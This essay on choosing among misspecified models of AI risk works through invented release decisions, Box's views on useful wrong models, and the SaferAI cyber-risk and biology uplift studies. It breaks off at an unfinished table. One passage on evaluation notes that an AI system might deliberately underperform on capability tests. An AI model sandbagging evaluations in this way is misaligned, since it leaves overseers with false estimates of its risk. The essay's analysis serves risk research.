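# Decision-making under misspecified models of AI risk

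## Choosing with models of AI risk that are known to be wrong

Decision-making under misspecified models is the study of how to choose when every available model of the situation is wrong to some degree. It belongs to decision theory, the study of reasonable choice under uncertainty, and most of its worked examples come from economics and climate policy. In *When Models Are Wrong*, Orlando describes a central banker who sets interest rates using macroeconomic models that leave out much of the economy, and a government that must decide on a carbon tax using climate scenarios that rival scientific communities built in different ways. Neither can wait for a correct model before deciding.

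People who make decisions about artificial intelligence are in the same position. A company must decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards, and a government must decide what to require of the company. Both decisions depend on how dangerous the system is, and the available estimates of that danger are rough and bitterly disputed.

### Models, options and expected utility

A model is a simplified description that assigns probabilities to what may happen. An insurer's table of house fires, for example, leaves out almost everything about any particular house but still gives a probability that it will burn down this year. A threat model is a narrower kind of model that describes how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and with what damage. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) outlines three pathways that could each be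 developed into a threat model. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars; AI might advance bioscience and other fields faster than anyone can govern them; or developers might lose control of an autonomous system that plans better than any person. These pathways are sketches, and much can go wrong in the further work needed to turn them into probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard account of choice under uncertainty in 1954. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, restates its three ingredients: states of the world, which together cover every way things might turn out; consequences; and acts, or options, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among options obey certain axioms will choose as if they assigned a single probability to each state and a single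 number, a utility, to each consequence, and always took the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. On this account, anyone who accepts the axioms ought to choose as though they had done this calculation, even if they never actually do it.

Suppose a developer has finished a new system. Releasing it now, without safeguards, brings a benefit of 10. Releasing it with safeguards brings only 8, since safeguards cost money and make the system less useful, but they cut the chance of a catastrophe by 90%. Holding the system back brings 0. A catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 in the same units. If p is the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards, then releasing now has an expected utility of 10 − 1,000p, and releasing with safeguards has one of 8 − 100p. The developer has three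 models that differ only in p, which is 0.1% in Model A, 1% in Model B and 5% in Model C.

| Option | Model A (0.1%) | Model B (1%) | Model C (5%) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 0 | −40 | −10.3 |
| Release with safeguards | 7.9 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Model A, immediate release is the developer's best option by a margin of 1.1. Under Models B and C, safeguards are better, and under Model C they are much better. The last column averages the three models with equal weight. Safeguards are also better on this average, and the −10.3 for immediate release comes almost entirely from Model C.

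All of these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The harm from a real catastrophe might be far more than a hundred times the benefit of a release. The value of zero for holding back assumes that no rival releases a similar system in the meantime. The 90% reduction in danger from safeguards is also an assumption, and a riskier one because all three models share it, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake. If the safeguards only halved the danger, their value under Model C would be −17 instead of 3.

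The equal weights also need a defence. They rest on the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace and treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. Formenti reports an objection by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that the principle treats two different situations as the same. Someone who has inspected a die has evidence that its faces are alike, whereas someone who knows nothing about three models only lacks evidence that they differ. The developer's equal weights rest on this lack of evidence, and they change with how the models are divided. If a colleague split Model A into two nearly identical versions, each of the four models would get a quarter, and the value of immediate release would rise from −10.3 to −5.5 although nobody had learned anything about the system.

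### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The economist Frank Knight complained in 1921 that nobody had ever properly separated uncertainty from the familiar notion of risk, in a passage that Hansen and Sargent quote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. In their 2017 lecture slides, *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci draw a finer division between risk (uncertainty within a model), ambiguity (uncertainty across models) and misspecification (uncertainty about models).

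The developer can be in any of these conditions. If the developer knew that Model B was correct, it would face only risk, because it would know that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but not whether one will happen. Under ambiguity, the developer doesn't know which of A, B and C to trust but assumes that one of them is right. Misspecification is worse. A model, or a whole set of models, is misspecified when the true process is not among the possibilities it allows. For example, the true chance might be 20%, it might rise as users find new things to do with the system, or the safeguards might tend to fail in the same cases where a catastrophe threatens.

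The best-known reason for hesitating to treat ambiguity as more risk and average it away is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each pair they choose the bet whose odds they know, but no single probability for black fits both choices. The first choice implies that black has a chance below one third, while the second implies a chance above one third, because yellow appears in both of those bets and cancels out.

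These choices violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on what they have in common. A strict follower of Savage must therefore consider the choices mistaken. Formenti, like Ellsberg, thinks they are defensible, at least when the stakes are high. Criteria that judge an option by its worst case across several models developed from this view.

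The person betting on Ellsberg's urn still knows that one of 61 candidate models is correct, because the number of black balls must be between 0 and 60. Formenti calls such confidence a luxury that people making decisions about war, health or the economy seldom have. The urn would become a case of misspecification if it might also hold a green ball, or if the person drawing might be peeking.

On one view, no one has a correct model outside thought experiments. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) takes literally the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, because every model is a simplification and therefore misspecified, usually in ways its builder cannot name. Its recurring example is a policymaker who must choose a climate policy using the existing climate models and suspects that all of them are misspecified.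 The paper drops the assumption, made in much formal work since Abraham Wald's in 1950, that the correct model is somewhere on the decision-maker's list.

One objection is that any particular suspicion can be added to the list of models. If the developer fears that the chance is 20%, adding a Model D with that figure turns the misspecification into ambiguity. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper in mathematical finance, acknowledges that the distinction may look artificial. As a rule of thumb, it uses "ambiguity" when the candidate models all belong to a restricted family, often one whose members differ only in the values of a few numbers, as A, B and C differ only in p.

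Formenti's answer goes deeper, I

 think, because it has a practical consequence. For Formenti the difference lies in what a person expects of further evidence. Someone who faces only ambiguity expects that enough of it would single out one model on the list. Someone who fears misspecification makes no such commitment. A developer of the former kind can hope to learn which of A, B and C is right; a developer of the latter kind may watch the evidence pile up and fit none of them.

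Fear of misspecification is hard to act on. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, observe that people would repair a model if they knew exactly what was wrong with it, but if they allow for too many possible flaws, they may have little of value left to say. In the developer's case, for example, if p could be anything from 0 to 100%, each of the three options is best for some value of p, so the analysis does not favor any of them.

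### Why AI risk is a hard case

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one star, and as many as four faces could have one, so the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. That range reflects ignorance about the die, and Lohn argues that such ignorance outweighs randomness in questions about AI catastrophe.

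Part of the trouble is a shortage of data. Computer networks are broken into often enough for analysts to keep statistics, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The worst kinds could happen only once, so analysts can't discover that a model is bad in the usual way, by seeing its predictions fail repeatedly. An insurer who underestimates the risk of fire soon notices the extra claims, while a developer who underestimates p may notice nothing for a long time. Even if Model C were right, and each release without safeguards carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, ten such releases in a row would all be safe about 60% of the time.

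The technology also changes while people are measuring it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), forecasters estimated the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured in hours of human expert effort. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. People may therefore learn little about a new system from evidence about the one it replaces.

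Unlike an earthquake, a person who wants to misuse an AI system can study its safeguards and look for gaps. A developer might find that its safeguards stop 90% of all known attacks, then see that figure fall as soon as attackers respond. Lohn notes that attackers' motives and new methods leave much unknown even about network break-ins, which are well documented.

### A 250-fold disagreement

Lohn illustrates the state of the evidence with two estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe: 0.001 from a group of "skeptics" and 0.25 from a "concerned" group, a 250-fold gap. The figures come from a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants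 were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and through the effective altruism community. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that holds world output or population at a tiny fraction of today's for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

The 250-fold gap is between the groups' initial medians, 0.10% and 25%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still more than 160-fold apart. The researchers picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure the range of opinion among experts at large, but it does show how far apart informed people can remain. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, and both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically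 relevant cognitive domains.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group relied on the precedent of humans, whose arrival often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Averaging the two groups' initial medians would give about 12.5%, which neither group's reasoning supports.

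Lohn suggests that the groups might differ less than they appear to. Suppose each group divides its confidence among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, and that its stated probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Skeptics who put 0.0005 on evidence for, 0.4995 on evidence against and 0.5 on ignorance would state 0.001. Concerned participants who put the same 0.0005 on evidence for, but only 0.0015 on evidence against and 0.998 on ignorance, would state 0.25. The groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for such a breakdown, and Lohn grants that their reasons suggest they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

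Past accuracy also doesn't settle whom a developer should believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 exercise in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI and other dangers. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would only have shown it was better at forecasting three years ahead, while the dispute is about 2100.

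## George Box on wrong models and useful ones

The developer cannot find out which of Models A, B and C is right, and probably none of them is. George Box, a British statistician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought everyone who uses a model is in this position. Much of his writing in the 1970s and 1980s is about how a false model can still be useful.

George Box wrote that all models are wrong in *Science and Statistics* (1976), and added that some are useful in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). In another version of the saying, the practical question is how wrong models must be before they stop being useful. This version is more practical because a decision-maker can often answer that question. Several websites credit it to page 424 of a 1987 textbook by Box and Norman Draper. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*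 (2025) reports that it is not on that page, and Today in Science History gives page 74 instead.

### Simple on purpose

Box's standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a close approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box saw no point in asking whether such a law is true, because the answer is no if truth means the whole truth. He cared whether the law is illuminating and useful.

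Box argued that a modeller who tries to remove a model's errors by adding detail will never finish. Suppose a statistician assumes that measurement errors follow the normal bell curve. Extreme errors may be more common than the curve allows, so the statistician adds a parameter for them. But the errors might also be lopsided, or each might depend on the one before, or on the one before that, and nobody has yet questioned the main formula or the choice of inputs. A developer who answers every doubt by adding a Model D, and then a Model E, has the same problem. Simple models also tend to give more precise estimates, because there are fewer unknown numbers to estimate from the data.

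### Sponsor, then critic

Box thought models should be built iteratively, since nobody can allow for everything in advance. An investigator proposes a simple model, analyses the data as if it were true, and then switches roles "from that of sponsor to that of critic". As critic, the investigator mainly examines the residuals, the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. A pattern in the residuals suggests what the model lacks, so the investigator revises it and repeats the process.

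Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, retells an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who was modelling the number of larvae in each plot of a field. Neyman began with the Poisson distribution, which fits when each larva arrives independently of the others, but the counts fit it badly. Dr. Beall, a larvae expert, explained that a moth lays a whole batch of eggs at one sitting and the larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva probably holds several from the same batch. Neyman then devised a distribution for clustered counts. He knew it was also false, but it was adequate for his pest control problem.

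Box formalized the loop between estimation and criticism in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which splits a model into two parts. The first part is used for estimation, which means inferring the unknown quantities from the data on the assumption that the model is true. The second is used for criticism, and gives the probability of each possible set of data if the model were true.

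An example in Box's *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) shows why both estimation and criticism are necessary. A model predicts that about 20% of trials will succeed, and the investigator runs ten. Three successes give no reason to doubt the model, because under it the chance of a result at least as improbable is 0.42. For eight successes that chance is 0.0013, which casts serious doubt on the model. Estimation alone would give no warning, because it would combine the eight successes with the original expectation into a compromise that resembles neither. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore estimate only after the check has failed to discredit the model.

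Comparing the listed models with one another is no substitute for this check. Box imagines three models whose probabilities, after some data, are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third would look safe to adopt even if a fourth model, which nobody had thought of, were a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Had the fourth been on the list, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001. By comparing A, B and C, the developer can learn at most which of them does best, whereas a predictive check might show that all three are bad.

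### Mice and tigers

In *Science and Statistics* Box warned scientists against worrying about mice when there are tigers about, meaning small errors when there are serious ones. His 1979 paper gives an example of a serious error. Coen, Gomme and Kendall had fitted an equation to 55 quarterly values of the *Financial Times* share index and concluded that car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier could predict share prices. Their method assumed that the errors in successive quarters were unrelated. When Box and his colleague Newbold allowed for a relation between them, both effects vanished, and the current share price gave much better forecasts than the equation.

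Box borrowed a rule from the study of measurement to tell which errors in a model matter. The error in an answer is roughly the error in the assumption multiplied by the rate at which the answer changes with that assumption. Suppose the developer relies on Model B's 1% and the true chance is 5%, so the assumption is off by 4 percentage points. Each point changes the value of immediate release by 10 and the value of release with safeguards by 1, so the first value is off by 40 and the second by 4. Box called a procedure robust if the departures from its assumptions that occur in practice have little effect on its answers. Release with safeguards is robust in this sense to errors in p, but immediate release isn't.

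Box thought the dangerous errors were those that lead an analysis badly astray and that checks are unlikely to catch. For example, departures from the bell curve too slight for a check to detect can ruin the result of Bartlett's test, a standard way to find out whether several groups vary equally. He advised using a more robust test from the start and, in general, building in protection against errors that are likely, harmful and hard to detect. He added that statisticians had not always worried about the right things.

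### Useful for which decision?

Whether a model is useful depends on its purpose. Mayo counts a model as useful if it is adequate for a problem, meaning that people can use it to find solutions that are at least approximately true. The developer must choose among immediate release, safeguards and holding back, and safeguards are the best choice under Model B. Immediate release would be better only if 10 − 1,000p were greater than 8 − 100p, which requires p to be below about 0.22%. Holding back would be better only if 8 − 100p were negative, which requires p to be above 8%. Model B could therefore overstate the danger fourfold, or understate it sevenfold, and the developer would still make the right choice. Safeguards are best across a 36-fold range of p, which is wide but much narrower than the 250-fold gap between the skeptics and the concerned group.

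If the true chance is 5%, Model B is badly wrong. The developer expects release with safeguards to be worth 7 when it should expect 3, but no other option is better. An insurer relying on Model B would do much worse, because it would charge 1 unit to cover a catastrophe after a release with safeguards when the average loss is 5. A model can also be nearly right and still mislead. If the true chance is 0.3%, Model A is off by only 0.2 percentage points, yet it favours immediate release even though release with safeguards is worth 0.7 more.

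Errors that are harmless separately can do damage together. Safeguards that only halved the danger would still be the best option at Model B's 1%, with a value of 3, and safeguards that work as promised are the best option at 5%. But if the risk is 5% and the safeguards only halve it, the case that gave −17 earlier, the developer should hold the system back. Box complained about fashionable studies that relaxed the assumption of a bell curve and kept all the others. Such studies can miss errors that matter only in combination. Formal sensitivity analysis can vary several assumptions at once.

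The statistician David Cox objected in 1995, in a comment that Mayo quotes, that it does not help just to say that all models are wrong. The word "model" already implies simplification, and much of science consists of building idealised pictures that capture the important, stable features of a system. The complaint is fair to the slogan but less so to Box, whose papers are mostly about which errors matter and how to find them. In an argument about AI policy, neither dismissing Model B as "only a model" nor defending it by saying that some models are useful helps the developer decide whether to change course. An argument that p is above 8% would be a reason to change, and so would evidence that the safeguards are weak.

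### Model-land

The range from 0.22% to 8% also depends on the model, which varies p but keeps the payoffs, the three options and the strength of the safeguards fixed. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) describe the mistake of forgetting that a result depends on its model. Model-land is their name for a hypothetical world in which models are tested against other models, every quantity is well defined, and people treat an event's frequency in a simulation as its probability in reality.

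A model's results can't include anything the model leaves out. When such an omission turns out to matter, Thompson and Smith call it a Big Surprise. For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, which may have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 from the start. Adding the missing piece after each surprise doesn't make the next forecast trustworthy. Small errors in a model can also lead to large errors in its results. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a slight error in the equations can grow until the forecast is wildly wrong, even if the starting conditions were perfect. This result comes from the mathematics of chaotic systems and may not apply to AI, but it is a reason to distrust the assumption that Model B must be roughly right because each of its parts is.

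Thompson and Smith see two ways out. The first is to make repeated predictions and compare them with what happens. This suits what they call weather-like tasks, since a weather service can issue a forecast every six hours for years and learn where its model fails. In climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may come long after the model has gone out of use. One of their examples is whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, which people tried to settle by calculation.

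For tasks like climate prediction, the remedy is for experts to judge how far to trust the model and to state that judgement openly, along with the model's limits. Climate models gave a central 90% range for the global temperature in 2100, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2013 that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This correction was larger than most of the refinements that many thousands of hours of work on the models had produced.

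### Can the loop work for a catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is a climate-like problem, so there is little data for Box's check. Suppose the developer treats each release as an independent trial and rejects a model once the record so far would have less than a 5% chance under it. Without safeguards, it would take 59 safe releases in a row to reject Model C and 299 to reject Model B. With safeguards, rejecting Model C would take 598, because safeguards prevent the events that would be evidence. No developer releases the same system that many times. A catastrophe on the first release would discredit Model A immediately, but too late to prevent the harm.

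Box considered the objection that much statistical work deals with a single set of data. He replied that many one-shot studies should never have happened, and suggested spending no more than a quarter of the budget on the first experiment, because its results would change the plan for the rest. He granted some exceptions. A trial meant to settle a public controversy, such as whether Laetrile cures cancer, may have to be definitive, and each round of a test of how paint weathers can take five to ten years. But a paint-maker can still use a bad result to improve the next batch, while an existential catastrophe may leave no opportunity to try again.

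The best reply on Box's behalf is that a threat model predicts not only a final disaster but also what AI systems can do, how often people misuse them, and how many attempts nearly succeed. Some of these predictions, like weather forecasts, can be checked soon after they are made. For example, the forecasts of how long a software task AI would complete by the end of 2026 were made only months before that date. Each measurement of task length strengthens or weakens the case for a threat model that depends on AI systems carrying out long tasks unaided.

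A hypothetical breakdown of Model B shows how much this can achieve. Its 1% might be the product of a 50% chance that the system has a dangerous capability, a 20% chance that someone then tries to use it, and a 10% chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe. Tests before release show that the system has the capability, which raises p to 2%. Reports of misuse then suggest that the chance of an attempt is nearer 40%, which raises p to 4%. The developer has found and corrected errors in two of the model's three numbers early and with little loss. Safeguards are still the best option, but the choice now depends on the third number. Holding back would be better if more than 20% of attempts would end in catastrophe, and neither the tests nor the misuse reports measure that share.

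Near misses are the most promising evidence about the final step, but they are ambiguous. An attack that safeguards stopped shows both that people are attacking and that the safeguards worked that time. Successful early predictions also only weakly support the estimate of the final step. As Thompson and Smith observe, tests against the past can easily show that a model is inadequate but have limited power to show that it is adequate. In the disputes over AI risk, for example, the skeptics and the concerned group already agreed about how capable AI would probably become, so correct predictions of capability would barely change their disagreement about catastrophe. The reply therefore justifies a great deal of early testing, which can eliminate bad threat models before anyone is hurt, but it does not make the estimate of the final step reliable.

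Box's other advice, to protect in advance against errors that would be harmful and hard to detect, applies to that step. How much protection to add is a matter of judgement. Box noted that people with little data depend heavily on their prior information, whether or not they use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose the developer puts 90% of its confidence in the equal-weight average of A, B and C, and reserves 10% for a situation that none of them describes, in which the safeguards don't work. Holding back is then the best option if the chance of a catastrophe in that situation is above about 6%. Neither the 10% nor the 6% comes from the three models, and the developer must defend its view of both on other grounds.

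## How AI threat models are built and where they go wrong

Analysts who build real threat models also multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as in the breakdown of Model B, but they use more steps and justify each number. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation call this probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst may build a fault tree, working back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree, working forward from one failure to its possible consequences. The analyst then estimates the probability of each branch. The results can be precise enough to use in regulation. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

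AI has nothing comparable yet. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize most published attempts to estimate AI risk for measuring only what a system can do. A capability is only a source of risk, so a test score should be one input to a threat model, which should then estimate the probability and amount of harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on whether AI makes biological attacks easier, describes the existing studies as early-stage and often speculative.

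### From a test score to a loss in dollars

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first attempts to model the whole chain from capability to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

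SaferAI started by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. The lists it drew on allow 560 combinations. The researchers removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. They also favoured attacks that already happen often. This left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

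Next, they split each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual loss. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. SaferAI also divides each attack into stages, using a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers may pursue, and assumes that the attack fails if any necessary stage fails. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore the product of the chances of success at each necessary stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

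The third step is to estimate the baseline risk, when attackers get little or no help from AI. The researchers based it mostly on statistics that predate widespread use of AI by criminals, case studies, and expert review. Data are scarce because attackers publish little about their work and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad figures by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one expert was tested, and planted errors are easier to catch than errors shared by the whole field.

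The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each.

In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, which is how much using AI increases someone's ability to do a task. They estimate the value of each factor on the assumption that a given task is the hardest an AI system can do and that attackers have full use of the system. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. For every value they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the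 truth lay in between. Ten factors at five levels of capability came to 50 estimates per expert per round, although the researchers skipped factors that were already near certain. This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

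The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Many runs produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about the number of attackers may also be pessimistic about the damage, and mixing answers from different people would hide that link.

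### Results that depend on who supplies the numbers

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still if an AI system was assumed to reliably do even the hardest benchmark tasks, which SaferAI calls saturation. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the saturation estimates are probably now the better guide.

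In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but does $50 million one time in ten. The average is $5.9 million, so an estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million cuts it by more than 80% for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues think that both the experts' reasoning about AI and their narrower ranges lowered the estimates.

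The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's had some reason to give wider ranges, but few did so consistently. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38 across experts and was only 0.08 for one of them. Another expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was about a third of the figure for attackers without AI.

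On the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the simulated ones. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. As the assumed capability rose, the human experts left more room for extreme losses, while the simulated experts showed no such pattern. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts alone for their uplift figures. If those models have the same bias, their loss estimates are too low and their ranges too narrow.

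In almost every scenario, the spread of possible losses widened as AI capability rose. The researchers also calculated that learning the true value of any one of the four factors would reduce the spread by a similar amount and leave most of the uncertainty in place. One proposed use of these models is to identify which unknown is most worth investigating, but here none stood out.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the comparisons can still help people set priorities, and that publishing figures lets critics identify which one they dispute. The advice is sound, but the comparisons may be less useful for setting priorities than they think, because a ranking of scenarios also depends on the simulated experts, whose estimates can be wrong by different amounts in different scenarios.

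### Kinds of error

A threat model can have a sound structure but wrong numbers, and multiplying those numbers compounds the errors. If all four factors in a cyber model are 50% too high, the expected loss is about five times too high. Doubling each of the three numbers behind Model B would raise p eightfold, enough to make holding back as good as release with safeguards.

The ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation are meant to cover only ambiguity about the parameters. Every draw uses the same scenarios and the same links between factors, so a wide spread of results does not show that the analyst has allowed for misspecification of the model's structure.

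A common mistake is to treat steps as independent when they share a cause. Suppose an attack has three stages, and on average 10% of attackers can manage each. If the stages are independent, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if the same skilled 10% can manage all three stages and everyone else can manage none, one in ten succeeds. Assuming independence would then understate the success rate by a factor of 100, even though the estimate for each stage was correct. SaferAI avoids the crudest form of this error by asking for the chance of each stage given success at the one before, but it leaves out other links. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success could be expected to attract more attackers, but they do not model this. If the success rate doubles and the number of attackers doubles in response, losses rise fourfold.

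They also describe a problem that could affect every scenario at once. Tests may fail to reveal everything an AI system can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because the system deliberately performed badly. All the estimates that depend on those tests would then be too low. They expect that the chance of this would outweigh every other parameter in a model that included it.

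A threat model can also omit the scenario that matters. When choosing which attacks to model, SaferAI favours those that have happened before, arguing that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next year. Analysts often add a "leak" term to this type of model, a small probability for routes to harm that nobody has described, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Estimates of relative uplift also can't measure the risk from attacks that do not yet happen, because their baseline has no attackers and no attempts, and any multiple of zero is zero. Box's fourth model, the one nobody had thought of, would be missing for the same reason.

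Analysts often cannot measure the quantity that matters, so they use a proxy. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. Yet phishing is the scenario with the largest estimated uplift at 2025 capability levels, so the study's most striking result is among the least supported by its benchmarks.

Finally, attackers and defenders adapt to each other. One well-known ransomware group used to both lock and steal its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it, which changes both the stages of an attack and the damage. SaferAI does not model how defenders might react to AI, because it expects attackers to adopt the technology faster. It also assumes that attackers can get past an AI developer's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimated losses, while the simulated experts' caution lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.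 To account for safeguards, an analyst could multiply the estimate by the probability that an attacker gains access to the dangerous capability, but would need to update that probability often as attackers adapt.

### A trial with 153 novices

Biology is an unusual case in which a proxy can be tested directly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on text questions about laboratory problems. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. A threat model based on these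 results would treat AI as a substitute for years of training.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI systems, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and little guidance. On the main measure, five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks.

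This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step, and more of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but even the top of the range is well short of 4.16. That figure measures accuracy on questions, and a threat model that used it for success at the bench would probably overstate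 AI's benefit at this step about threefold.

Several causes may explain the gap. The AI systems often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Some of the skill is manual and visual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. People may also have used the systems badly. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the AI systems alone often outscored the novices who used them. If poor use was the main cause, the gap could shrink as people gain practice, even without better AI.

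Threat models depend on expert judgment, which the trial also tested. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of novices that would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
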